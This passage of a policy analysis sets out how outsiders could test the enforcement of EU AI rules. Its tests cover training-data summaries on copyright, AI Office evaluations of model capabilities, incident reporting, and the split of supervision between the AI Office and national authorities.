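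The copyright requests are the earliest useful test of enforcement because outsiders can check the result. Each company that had not published a summary of its training data should now publish one. If most have detailed summaries by the summer of 2027, the requests will have worked without a fine. If many still have none and the Commission has taken no further step, other companies will reasonably conclude that they can ignore a first request.

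For safety, the best evidence would be an evaluation that led to a change. The AI Office might test a model's hacking skills, find them well above the level in the company's Model Report, and require stronger safeguards. Outsiders could see this only if the Office published enough about it. The Omnibus requires the Office to publish its decisions on systems, including the company's name, the main content and any penalty. The rule does not cover decisions on models, but the Commission could publish those in the same way, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

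The duty to report incidents can be tested too. Outsiders discovered two of the best-known incidents of 2026. If companies started telling the AI Office about most incidents within days, and before journalists learned of them, the duty would be working. A rise in the number of reports would then be a good sign, at least at first.

No one can properly test the split between regulators before December 2027. Researchers could then send matched complaints about two similar CV tools, one supervised by the AI Office and the other by a national authority, and compare how long each regulator took and what it demanded.
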